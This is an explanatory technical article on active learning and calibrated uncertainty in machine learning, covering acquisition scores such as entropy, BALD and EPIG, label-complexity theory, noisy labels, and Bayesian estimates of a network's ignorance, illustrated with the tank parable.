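# Choosing informative queries and expressing calibrated doubt in deep learning systems

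## The basic ideas of asking for labels and stating doubt

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the learner, the program being trained, chooses which examples someone will label. In ordinary supervised learning, the learner receives a fixed set of labelled examples. A related body of work studies the probabilities that a learner assigns to its answers and how far users can trust them. Both subjects depend on estimating what the learner has not yet learned. With a good estimate, the learner can request labels for the examples that would improve it most, and users can rely on its high-confidence answers and check the rest.

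Raw images, text and recordings are cheap, but paying people to label them is expensive, which explains much of the interest in choosing informative queries. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that marking the individual sounds in recorded speech can take 400 times as long as the recording, or nearly seven hours for one minute. ImageNet, the collection of about 15 million labelled pictures behind much of the early progress in image recognition, took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years, according to *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023).

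### The tank parable

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells a well-known story about the US army. The army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They look again at the photographs and find that it has learned to sort them by brightness, because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud.

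This story is a parable and probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back decades, which differ on the year, the place, the photographs and what the network had learned. The most likely origin is a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speaker in the early 1960s, suggesting that a network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that it had. Taylor and colleagues cite Dreyfus and Dreyfus as their source, who called the story a "legend" in 1992 and whose version was about woods with and without tanks.

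The logic of the story still holds. Two rules, "this is a Soviet tank" and "this is a bright picture", fit every training photograph equally well, so further study of the same photographs cannot distinguish them. Taylor and colleagues want a system that would recognise that its training set contains no Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and would ask the user about such cases. They call this problem inductive ambiguity identification. The system must detect the cases that the training data leave open and query the user only when necessary. The last condition matters because a system that asked about every photograph would avoid mistakes but save the user no work. They regard the underlying technical challenge as what other researchers call distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it meets in use.

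### The active learning loop

An active learner usually trains a first model on a handful of labelled examples. It then ranks the unlabelled candidates by an acquisition score, the simplest of which is the model's uncertainty about the label. The learner sends the top candidate to the labeller (the person or system that answers queries), adds the newly labelled example to its training set and trains again. It repeats this loop until it has used up its labelling budget, the number of labels it may request. To test whether choosing the queries helped, researchers compare the result with a random baseline, the same model trained on the same number of labelled examples chosen at random.

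Settles gives a small real example in which a model has to separate messages about baseball from messages about hockey in a collection of 2,000. After 30 queries chosen by uncertainty, the model classified 81% correctly, compared with 73% for the random baseline. He also illustrates the method with 400 artificial points in two clouds, where 30 chosen labels gave 90% accuracy and 30 random ones gave 70%. This larger gap deserves less weight because the random draw was an unlucky one. The clouds are so far apart that a straight line midway between them would classify about 98% of the points correctly.

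In the most common setting, the learner has a pool of unlabelled examples and can score and rank them all before choosing which to have labelled. In a stream, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide immediately whether to request a label or discard the example. This suits a small device without the memory to hold a pool.

A learner can also synthesise its queries by making up examples and asking for their labels. This gives it the most freedom, but people may be unable to label the examples. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang asked people to label handwritten characters composed by the learner. Many of the images were hybrids of several characters that the people could not recognise. This problem does not arise when a laboratory experiment provides the label. In 2004, King and colleagues built a "robot scientist" that designed and ran its own experiments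 on yeast, with the label being whether the yeast grew. Settles reports that its materials cost a hundredth as much as those for randomly generated experiments, and a third as much as those for always running the cheapest experiment.

### Finding a threshold on a line

The standard example of how choosing queries can reduce the number of labels needed uses points on the line from 0 to 1. A point's label is 1 if it lies above some unknown threshold and 0 if it lies below, and the labeller never errs. The learner has to locate the threshold to within 0.001.

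Suppose the threshold is 0.3. The learner queries the midpoint, 0.5, and gets the label 1, so the threshold must lie between 0 and 0.5. It queries 0.25 and gets 0, which leaves the interval from 0.25 to 0.5. A query at 0.375 returns 1, which leaves 0.25 to 0.375. Each label halves the interval, so its length after *n* labels is 1/2ⁿ. Ten labels reduce it to 1/1,024, just under the target.

The remaining stretch is an example of a version space, the set of hypotheses that fit all the labels seen so far. Here, each hypothesis is a possible position of the threshold. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (2012) describes the version space on the line as a segment from *a* to *b*, where querying a point inside the segment leaves either the part below that point or the part above it.

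Random labelling wastes most of its labels on points outside the segment, where the learner could have deduced the answer. With *n* labels scattered at random, the nearest labelled point on either side of the threshold is about 1/*n* away on average, so a precision of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives a general formula in which log₂(*m*) + 1 chosen labels are as useful as *m* random ones, so 11 chosen labels can replace 1,000 random ones. The advantage grows as the required precision increases. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta calculates that bisection needs about 20 labels where a supervised learner needs a million.

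Even if the learner can't query arbitrary points, it can draw about 1,000 unlabelled points, sort them and query the median, then keep querying the median of whichever half remains. This reduces only the number of labels, and the learner still needs as many raw examples as before. The queries don't have to be at the exact midpoint. In a stream, a learner can request the label of any point that falls inside the current segment and deduce the labels of all the others. This rule also needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels for an error of ε.

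The threshold example makes active learning look better than it often is, though. If each label had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, all ten would be right only about 35% of the time, and a single wrong answer permanently puts the true threshold outside the remaining segment. A slight change to the question can also remove the saving, even with perfect labels. Suppose that the positive points fill one interval of length 0.001 and everything else on the line is negative. Divide the line into 1,000 slots, with the interval in one of them. Each negative answer rules out only one slot, so the learner needs about 500 queries for an even chance of finding the right one. Dasgupta proved in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that no querying scheme avoids this problem. If the interval were long, a few random queries would hit it and bisection would then find both ends. The saving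 therefore depends partly on the answer, which the learner cannot know beforehand. Zhu similarly summarises the theory as showing that savings as large as those in the threshold example typically appear only for fairly simple hypothesis classes and under favourable noise conditions.

Bisection also assumed that the learner was searching over the right feature. In the tank parable, the version space contains rules about brightness and rules about tank shape. A learner that considered only brightness could find its cut-off to three decimal places and be no closer to recognising a tank. The useful query is a picture to which the two kinds of rule give different labels, and Taylor and colleagues suggest an American tank on a sunny day. If the whole pool was photographed on the same two days, it contains no such picture, so someone would have to enlarge the pool or the learner would have to synthesise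 the image.

### Two kinds of doubt

Before anyone labels that image of an American tank in sunshine, a learner might reasonably give "Soviet" a 50% chance, the same as it would give heads on the next toss of a fair coin. Its doubt about the tank is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove, and here one label may be enough. Its doubt about the coin is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the learner collects because the outcome itself is noisy.

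A short formula separates the two. Let each plausible hypothesis *h* give probability *pₕ* to the label 1, and let *p̄* be the average of these probabilities, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis is. Then

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *pₕ*(1 − *pₕ*) + variance of *pₕ*.

The left side is the total uncertainty about the label. The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that would remain if the learner knew which hypothesis was true. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which measures how far the hypotheses disagree. For the tank, half the weight lies on hypotheses that give probability 1 and half on hypotheses that give 0, so the total of 0.25 is all disagreement. For the coin, every hypothesis gives 0.5, so the same total is all noise. A learner that keeps only the average *p̄* cannot distinguish these cases, and if it always queries where *p̄* is nearest to 0.5, it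 may use all its queries on coin tosses.

The division depends on what the learner can observe. If a photograph of a tank is too blurred to label, it is noise to a learner that has only that photograph, but a sharper picture of the same tank might make the label clear.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the claims that a learner makes at 80%, 80% are true. It is a property of a group of claims, since any single claim simply turns out true or false. To train or judge a forecaster one claim at a time, researchers use a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. The squared error is one. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected penalty is

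*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest exactly when *q* equals *p*. Plain absolute error looks just as sensible and fails this test. With a true probability of 80%, an honest report of 80% has an expected penalty of 0.32, while a report of 100% has one of only 0.20. A forecaster trained on that score learns to exaggerate.

Calibration concerns averages, so a calibrated learner can still be badly wrong about a particular kind of case. It might report 95% confidence and be right on 95% of all photographs, yet misclassify every American tank in sunshine. Taylor and colleagues raise this objection to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels containing the true one in, say, about 95% of cases. They consider such a guarantee insufficient where even one error could be highly undesirable.

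### Why good questions and honest confidence can come apart

A learner can be perfectly calibrated and still have no basis for choosing which labels to request. If half the army's photographs show Soviet tanks, a learner that answers "50%" to every one is calibrated, but it is equally unsure about all of them, so its queries are no better than random. Its squared error is 0.25 on every photograph, while that of a learner that could recognise tanks would be close to zero.

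A poorly calibrated model can still choose the same queries as a well-calibrated one. Suppose a model labels three photographs with confidences of 55%, 70% and 90%, and these figures are accurate. A second model gives the same labels but with confidences of 90%, 97% and 99.9%. If queries are chosen by ranking the photographs from most to least uncertain, both models produce the same order, and the same photograph goes to the labeller first. But someone who relies on the second model's 90% will be wrong 45% of the time, rather than the 10% they expect.

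Misplaced confidence harms active learning when it changes the order in which points are queried. Dasgupta gives an example in which the points lie on a line in four groups. The two outer groups together hold 90% of the points, and the two inner groups hold 5% each. A small random initial sample is likely to come entirely from the outer groups. The learner then draws its first boundary through one inner group and keeps querying near that boundary. It never gets a label from the other inner group and remains "mistakenly confident" about all of it. Even with unlimited labels, it settles on a rule with 5% error when one with 2.5% was available. The remedy Dasgupta describes is to judge confidence by the whole version space rather than by the single best hypothesis, because the version space still contains thresholds on both sides of the neglected group.

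### Answering, asking and abstaining

Given a new case, a system of this kind can answer, ask for the label, or abstain, which means declining to answer or handing the case to a person. Asking and abstaining may both send a photograph to the same expert, but only asking adds the expert's reply to the training set, where it can improve later answers. Asking therefore makes sense when the doubt is epistemic and similar cases will come up again. The learner gains very little from the label for a coin toss or for a photograph that no expert could read.

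A learner should abstain when the penalty for abstaining is lower than the penalty it expects for answering. In the version that Zhu studies, the penalty for abstaining is slightly lower than the expected penalty for a random guess between two labels, which is wrong half the time. If abstaining counts as 0.4 of an error, a calibrated learner that is 70% sure should answer, because it expects 0.3 of an error. At 55% it expects 0.45 and should abstain. Abstention also changes how many labels the learner needs. A learner that must always answer can request a great many labels just to find out which answer has a 51% chance of being right in a very noisy case, while a learner that may abstain can skip such cases. With abstention allowed, Zhu obtains the exponential reduction in labels seen in the threshold example without assuming that the labels are nearly free of noise.

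## How to score a candidate query

The acquisition scores that take the least compute measure the model's uncertainty about the label. Those that take more compute estimate how much the label would change the model or its predictions on the cases that matter. Almost all of these scores require probabilities from the model, and deep networks do not produce reliable ones without extra work.

### Least confidence, margin and entropy

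Let *P*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model gives to label *y* for example *x*. Three common scores need nothing else.

- **Least confidence** is 1 − *P*(*y*₁|*x*), where *y*₁ is the most probable label. The learner queries the example with the highest value.
- **Margin** is *P*(*y*₁|*x*) − *P*(*y*₂|*x*), the gap between the two most probable labels. The learner queries the example with the smallest gap.
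- **Entropy** is *H* = −Σ *P*(*y*|*x*) log₂ *P*(*y*|*x*), summed over all the labels. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome, and the learner queries the example with the highest value.

With two labels, these scores always produce the same ranking, because each depends only on how close the probability is to 0.5. With three labels they can each choose a different example:

| Candidate | Probabilities of the three labels | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
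|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.01** | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | **0.55** | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.22 | **1.52** |

Margin favours examples where the two most probable labels are nearly tied, even if every other label has almost no probability. Entropy also includes uncertainty among the unlikely labels, which can dominate the score when there are hundreds of them. Least confidence is convenient when the label is a whole sequence of tags for a sentence, since it needs only the probability of the most probable sequence, and Settles reports that it works well there.

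All three require one prediction per candidate. They can also favor outliers. An example far from all the others may score highly because it lies on the model's decision boundary, even though the learner would learn little about the rest of the pool from its label. One remedy is to multiply the score by the example's average similarity to the pool, raised to a power β that controls how much similarity counts. This requires comparing every pair of examples, but the learner can do so once and store the results if the similarity measure doesn't depend on the model.

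### Query by committee

In query by committee, which Seung and colleagues proposed in 1992, the learner trains several models on the same labels and queries the example on which they disagree most. The models need to differ while still fitting the data, which can be done by training each on a different random resample of the labelled examples. The computation for training and prediction grows in proportion to the number of models, but Settles reports good results with committees of only two or three.

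The simplest measure of disagreement is vote entropy. Each of the *C* models votes for its most probable label, and the score is the entropy of the vote shares, −Σ (*V*(*y*)/*C*) log₂ (*V*(*y*)/*C*), where *V*(*y*) is the number of votes for *y*. Vote entropy ignores how confident the models are. If two models give label 1 a probability of 0.51 and two give it 0.49, the score is the maximum of 1 bit, although the models practically agree.

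A finer measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The learner computes the divergence of each model's prediction from the committee's average prediction, and takes the mean:

(1/*C*) Σ over models *c* of Σ over labels *y* of *P*_c(*y*|*x*) log₂ [*P*_c(*y*|*x*) / *P̄*(*y*|*x*)].

For the four models above, it comes to about 0.0003 bits.

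### Separating noise from ignorance with BALD

In this example, four equally weighted models score three candidates, and each candidate has two possible labels. For candidate A, all four models give label 1 a probability of 0.5. For B, two models give it 0.99 and two give it 0.01. For C, all four give it 0.9.

| Candidate | Average prediction | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy of the models (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
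|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

A and B both have an entropy of 1 bit, and least confidence and margin would also score them equally. But every model gives each class a 50% probability on A, so A's label can't show which model is right. On B, each model predicts one class with near certainty, and half of the models must be wrong.

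The last column is the score known as BALD, from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They start from the information that a label is expected to give about the model's parameters θ:

BALD(*x*) = *H*(θ) − expected *H*(θ after seeing *y*).

*H*(θ) is 2 bits because the four models are equally likely. Suppose the label of B is 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the label, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Two models end up with weights of 0.495 each and the other two with 0.005 each. The entropy of these weights is 1.08 bits, so the label removed 0.92 bits of uncertainty. A label of 0 would remove the same amount. On C, even the unexpected label 0 multiplies all four weights by 0.1, so rescaling returns them to a quarter each.

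Calculating the score this way requires an update of the model for every candidate and every possible label, or 20,000 updates for a pool of 10,000 examples with two labels. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by using the symmetry of mutual information: the label tells the learner as much about the parameters as the parameters would tell it about the label. The score is therefore also

BALD(*x*) = *H*(*y*|*x*) − average over θ of *H*(*y*|*x*, θ),

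which is the third column of the table minus the fourth. It splits uncertainty in the same way as the variance formula for the tank and the coin, with entropy in place of variance. The learner now needs only one set of plausible models and one prediction from each of them per candidate. When the models carry equal weight, the result is identical to the committee's average Kullback–Leibler divergence.

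BALD detects ignorance only where the models disagree. If all four had learned to sort tanks by brightness, they would agree about an American tank in sunshine, and its information gain would be zero even though they were all wrong.

### Expected model change and expected error reduction

Another approach is to query the example that would change the model most. Models trained by gradient descent adjust their parameters along the gradient of the training loss, so the length of the gradient indicates how far a new example would push them. The learner doesn't know the label yet, so it averages over the possibilities:

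EGL(*x*) = Σ *P*(*y*|*x*) ‖∇ℓ(*x*, *y*)‖.

Expected gradient length scores a candidate by the size of the gradient its label would produce, averaged over the possible labels using the model's predicted probabilities. It requires computing one gradient for each possible label of each candidate. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier with two labels, the gradient is (*p* − *y*)*x*, where *p* is the predicted probability of label 1 and *y* is the label, 0 or 1. The score is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*)‖*x*‖, which is the model's uncertainty multiplied by the size of the input. It can be high because *p* is near 1/2 or because the input is unusually large, so a query that changes the model a lot may not improve it.

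Expected error reduction aims directly at the learner's future mistakes. Roy and McCallum, in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction* (2001), describe the procedure. For each candidate *x* and each possible label *y*, the learner adds the pair to its training set, retrains, and estimates the error of the new model on the pool. It averages these estimates over the possible labels and queries the candidate with the lowest result. If the learner measures error by log loss, it minimises

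Σ *P*(*y*|*x*) × [average entropy of the retrained model's predictions on the pool].

An isolated outlier scores badly because learning its label hardly affects the predictions on other examples. An example whose label is random scores badly for much the same reason. On two document-classification tasks, the method reached 85% of full performance with a quarter of the labels that a density-weighted committee needed.

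The drawback is the amount of computation. With 10,000 candidates and ten labels, choosing one query takes 100,000 retrainings, each followed by predictions on the whole pool. Roy and McCallum used naive Bayes, a classifier based on word counts, so adding a new document changes only a few counts. They also suggest considering only some of the candidates and estimating the error on a few hundred examples. Even with these shortcuts, retraining a large neural network takes a lot of computation.

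The method also relies on the model to estimate its own error, and a retrained model that became confidently wrong about the pool would appear to have improved. Naive Bayes is especially prone to extreme probabilities, so Roy and McCallum averaged the predictions of several models trained on resampled data.

Fisher information, a matrix that describes how strongly the data constrain each of the model's parameters, gives a way to estimate the effect on future error with less computation. The learner favors candidates that would constrain the parameters that predictions for the rest of the pool depend on. According to Settles, scoring each candidate requires inverting a matrix with one row per parameter, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Even a small network with a million parameters would need an approximation.

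### Information about the predictions that matter

BALD treats all information about the parameters as equally useful. Suppose the four models must eventually classify cases like the target below, and the learner can query either B or a new candidate, D. The numbers are each model's probability for label 1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
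| Candidate D | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Target | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

BALD ranks B above D, with scores of 0.92 and 0.53 bits. But B's label only separates models 1 and 2 from models 3 and 4, and the two models in each pair give different predictions for the target, so the combined prediction stays at 0.5 whatever the label is. D's label separates the models by what they predict for the target. If D's label is 1, the combined prediction for the target rises from 0.5 to 0.892.

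Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose a score that detects this difference, the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It measures how much the candidate's label *y* is expected to tell the learner about the label *y*\* of a randomly drawn target *x*\*:

EPIG(*x*) = average over *x*\* of Σ *p*(*y*, *y*\*) log₂ [*p*(*y*, *y*\*) / (*p*(*y*) *p*(*y*\*))],

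where the sum runs over all pairs of labels. If the two labels are independent according to the models, the ratio in the brackets is 1 and its logarithm is 0. EPIG is therefore 0 for B, while for D it is 0.51 bits.

To compute the joint probability *p*(*y*, *y*\*), the learner multiplies each model's predictions for the candidate and the target, then averages the products over the models. With *K* models and *M* sampled targets, the computation per candidate grows with *M* × *K*, compared with *K* for BALD in classification. The learner doesn't retrain a model to evaluate a candidate, so EPIG serves nearly the same purpose as expected error reduction with much less computation.

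Bickford Smith and colleagues also give an extreme example of the mismatch using a Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions and assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs. The task is to predict the function between 0 and 1, but the learner queries it at *M*, 2*M*, 3*M* and so on up to *M*². As *M* grows, these points move further from the region of interest and from one another. Each query still provides new information about the function near that point, so the total BALD score goes to infinity while the information about the task goes to zero.

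In one experiment, a learner could request 50 labels from a pool of 100,000 points in a two-dimensional problem. BALD tended to choose points at the far edges and did much worse than the random baseline, while EPIG performed well. Enlarging the pool made BALD worse, because a larger pool contains more extreme points. The pool and the test data came from the same distribution, so distribution shift was not the cause.

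Another experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model only had to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers, and the labeller answered "neither" for the other eight. EPIG far outperformed BALD. It kept its advantage when the learner had no information about which images it would later face and drew its targets from the pool instead. This is reassuring, since a builder may have no sample from the deployment setting, but these were small problems, and the researchers who proposed EPIG ran the tests.

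*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces EPIG to a score that David MacKay introduced in 1992. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG, in the form used for Gaussian processes, does not reward learning the model's hyperparameters, such as how quickly the function varies. A learner that starts with the wrong values may need to correct them first. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies EPIG to tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables. Such a network takes the labelled rows as part of its input and needs no retraining. As in expected error reduction, the learner evaluates a candidate by adding it to the labelled rows with each possible label and observing how the predictions for the target rows change.

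### Querying only where hypotheses disagree

A sensible score doesn't guarantee that the learner will save labels. The best-known proofs of savings concern a simpler rule, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994. The learner considers unlabelled examples one at a time and requests an example's label only if two hypotheses in the version space disagree on it, as when searching for a threshold in a stream. *Activized Learning* calls such methods "mellow" because they skip labels the learner could deduce but don't rank the remaining examples.

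The saving depends on how quickly the disputed region shrinks as the surviving hypotheses get better. The disagreement coefficient measures this. Let *h*\* be the best hypothesis, and let *B*(*h*\*, *r*) be the set of hypotheses that differ from it on at most a fraction *r* of the data. DIS(*B*) is the set of examples on which some members of *B* disagree. Then

θ = the largest value, over all *r* > 0, of Pr[DIS(*B*(*h*\*, *r*))] / *r*.

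This θ is a number unrelated to the model's parameters. For thresholds on an evenly covered line, the hypotheses within *r* of the best one are those whose threshold is at most *r* away from the best threshold. They disagree over a stretch of length 2*r*, so θ is 2.

A rough calculation shows why a small coefficient θ leads to a logarithmic number of labels. Suppose every surviving hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction *r* of the data. The next example is then in dispute with probability at most θ*r*. To halve *r*, the learner must look at about *d*/*r* examples, where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. It needs labels for only the disputed examples, about θ*r* × *d*/*r* = θ*d* of them. Reaching an error of ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings, so the total is about θ*d* log₂(1/ε) labels, compared with about *d*/ε for random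 labelling. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of this bound that contains log²(1/ε) and some smaller factors.

Query by committee has a related guarantee based on information gain. *Activized Learning* describes a 1997 result by Freund and colleagues that the saving is exponential if the expected gain per query never falls below some positive constant. Bisection meets this condition because it gains a full bit from every label. In the earlier example of a short interval hidden in one of 1,000 slots, the learner needs about 10 bits to find the interval, but its first query yields only 0.011 bits on average.

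The logarithmic count depends on strong assumptions. The examples must be independent draws from the distribution on which the learner will be tested. Some hypothesis in the class must label every example correctly, the labeller must make no mistakes, and θ must stay small as ε shrinks. The learner must also be able to tell whether any two surviving hypotheses disagree on an example, which is easy on a line but can be intractable for richer classes. If a neural network is large enough to fit any labelling of the pool, the rule saves no labels, because two versions of the network can fit all the known labels and still predict different labels for any remaining example.

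Researchers have calculated the coefficient for several simple classes. For linear classifiers with data spread evenly over a sphere, *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) shows that a generalised version grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives the first bound for decision trees, which classify an example by a series of tests on its features. On a dataset of *n* examples, the coefficient is at most of order (ln *n*)^*d* for trees of height *d*, if no path tests the same feature twice. For a million examples, ignoring constants, this bound is about 2,600 at height 3 and 500,000 at height 5. Without the paper's assumptions, the coefficient has no useful bound.

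### Harder classes

Intervals on a line are only slightly more complicated than thresholds, but the coefficient can be very large. If the best hypothesis labels everything negative, every interval of length *r* differs from it on a fraction *r* of the data. Together, these intervals cover the whole line, so at least one of them disagrees with the best hypothesis on each example, and the ratio is 1/*r*. The learner then needs on the order of 1/ε labels, as many as if it chose examples at random.

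Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, explain such failures with the star number. This is the largest number of points for which some hypothesis *h*₀ has, for each point, a rival that differs from *h*₀ on that point and none of the others. For thresholds it is 2, because only the nearest point on each side of the threshold can change its label alone. For intervals it is infinite, because a short interval can contain any one point and exclude the rest. If *h*₀ is true, the learner can rule out each rival only by querying the point where it differs. Hanneke and Yang show that the disagreement coefficient and nearly all other measures in the literature equal the star number in the worst case over data distributions. They add that most classes of interest seem to resemble intervals rather than thresholds when labels are noise-free.

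These negative results arise partly because confirming that an answer is right can take many more labels than finding it. If every point on the line is negative, a learner that guesses "all negative" is correct immediately, but it needs about 1/ε labels to rule out a positive interval. *Activized Learning* considers learners that only have to find a good classifier, without verifying that it is good. For any class with finite VC dimension and noise-free labels, it shows how to convert any method that uses random labels into an active one that eventually needs fewer, for every nontrivial target. The guarantee is less useful to someone with a fixed label budget, because it doesn't include a rule for when to stop, and the advantage may appear only at very low error rates.

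### Noisy labels

If labels are sometimes wrong, the learner can't discard a hypothesis after one contradiction, so it can keep every hypothesis whose measured error is close to the lowest. Huang, Agarwal and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning*, analyse a method of this kind that requests labels at random within the disputed region. After *n* examples, the main term in their bound on the number of labels is 4θ × err × *n*, where err is how often the best hypothesis is wrong inside that region. If err is 5%, this term allows up to 40% of the examples to need labels when θ is 2, and all of them when θ is 5. If err is zero, the term vanishes and the count is logarithmic again.

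Better algorithms can't remove this dependence on *n* altogether. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) notes that a term of err × *n* is unavoidable in the worst case. For two decades, researchers could not show that active learning always helps with arbitrary noise, because their bounds also contained θ or a similar quantity. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes that quantity from the main term, which is then smaller than for random labelling by a factor proportional to the best hypothesis's error rate. If that rate is 5%, the learner might need about a twentieth as many labels, up to a constant. The saving is substantial but far from exponential, since the number of labels still roughly quadruples each time the permitted excess error is halved.

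More favourable kinds of noise allow larger savings. The binary search in the threshold example succeeded only 35% of the time when each label had a 10% chance of being wrong. If the learner could ask about each midpoint seven times and take the majority answer, it would succeed about 97% of the time with 70 labels. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) uses repeated queries in this way and finds that the saving can still be exponential. Its labeller gives an independent answer each time. But a person who misreads a photograph will probably misread it again, so in practice the learner would have to ask several people, who may all make the same mistake.

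Hanneke and Yang study an intermediate case, Tsybakov noise, in which any hypothesis that is nearly as accurate as the best one must also give nearly the same labels. Active learning then needs fewer labels than random labelling in the worst case for every class of finite VC dimension, except at the extreme noise settings. This includes intervals, for which active learning has no such advantage when the labels are perfect. Random labelling has to collect many labels everywhere to average out the noise, while their learner estimates how noisy each point is and avoids requesting too many labels for the noisiest ones. A learner that fails to do this shows what *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls "noise-seeking" behaviour, the same mistake as querying candidate A.

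### Asking for a counterexample

A learner that has one positive example can find both ends of an interval by bisection, so Beygelzimer and colleagues let the learner make a different kind of request, called a search query. The learner presents its version space, and a person returns a labelled example that every surviving hypothesis gets wrong, or reports that none exists. For a hate speech filter, a random batch of text may contain no positive examples, but a person can find some with a simple web search.

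Their algorithm, LARCH, starts with the simplest class of hypotheses, which might contain only "everything is negative". A counterexample shows that the class is too simple, so the learner moves to a richer one, such as a single interval. It then requests ordinary labels wherever the remaining hypotheses disagree. The counterexamples greatly reduce how many labels it needs, because once the learner knows one point inside the interval, the disagreement coefficient falls from about 1/ε to at most 4. For a target made up of *k* intervals, LARCH needs at most *k* + log₂(1/ε) searches, or about 11 for one interval and an error ε of 0.001.

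Search queries could also help in the tank parable, where every hypothesis under consideration might depend on brightness. An ordinary query can only help the learner choose among those hypotheses, but a photograph of an American tank in sunshine would show they are all wrong. The guarantee assumes that the person will find such a photograph whenever one exists, which is much harder than labelling a picture the learner has already chosen.

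## How to get an estimate of ignorance from a deep network

BALD and EPIG need several plausible models whose predictions differ wherever the labelled data don't determine the answer, but ordinary training produces a single network. Methods for getting these varied predictions range in computation from fitting one extra linear layer to training the whole network many times, and each method fails to capture some kinds of ignorance.

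### Why one network's confidence is not enough

The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

*P*(*y*|*x*) = exp(*f*_y(*x*)) / Σ exp(*f*_k(*x*)), summed over all labels *k*.

With two labels, only the difference *d* between the scores matters, and the probability of the first label is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)).

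These probabilities describe one fitted function and don't reflect the others that would have fitted the data equally well. Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026), in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, imagine a university with ten equally accurate models for admitting students. All ten accept Alice, while five accept Mike and five reject him. If the university had trained only one of the ten, it would have had a clear answer about Mike and no sign that an equally accurate model would have given the opposite one.

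Softmax probabilities can also approach 1 far from any training data. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is a patchwork of linear functions. Far enough out in any direction, a single linear function applies, and the scores typically grow in proportion to distance. Suppose that the labelled inputs lie between −2 and 2 and that the fitted difference is *d* = 2*x*. At *x* = 1, the network gives the first label a probability of 88%. At *x* = 10, where it has no data, it gives 99.9999998%. Temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number, would lower both figures but leave the network more confident at 10 than at 1.

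Averaging over many plausible slopes helps more. If the slopes are normally distributed around 2 with a standard deviation of 2, about 16% of them are negative, so the average probability cannot exceed 84%, however large *x* is. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Kristiadi and colleagues showed in 2020 that applying this kind of averaging to the last layer alone measurably reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks.

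### A Bayesian linear layer on fixed features

The method that needs the least computation starts from a large network already trained on other data. The learner runs each example through it once and stores the activations of the last hidden layer, a list of numbers φ(*x*) called features. It then fits a linear model *w*·φ(*x*) and keeps a probability distribution over the weights *w* instead of a single best value.

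For regression, the calculation is exact. Let each weight have a prior variance of 1, let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels, and let each row of the matrix Φ hold the features of one labelled example. The covariance of the weights after training is

*S* = (*I* + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹,

and the variance of the prediction for a new example is φ(*x*)ᵀ*S*φ(*x*) + σ². The first term is epistemic and shrinks as relevant labels arrive. The second is aleatoric.

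The tank parable shows what this method can detect. Suppose there are two features, brightness (1 for sunshine, −1 for cloud) and shape (1 for Soviet, −1 for American), and the label is 1 for Soviet and −1 for American. The army has 100 photographs, all of Soviet tanks in sunshine or American tanks under cloud, and σ² is 1. For another Soviet tank in sunshine, the epistemic variance is 2/201, or about 0.01. For an American tank in sunshine it is 2, the same as before the learner saw any photographs, because the data fix the sum of the two weights at about 1 but not how that sum is divided between brightness and shape. A learner using this model would therefore query the American tank in sunshine.

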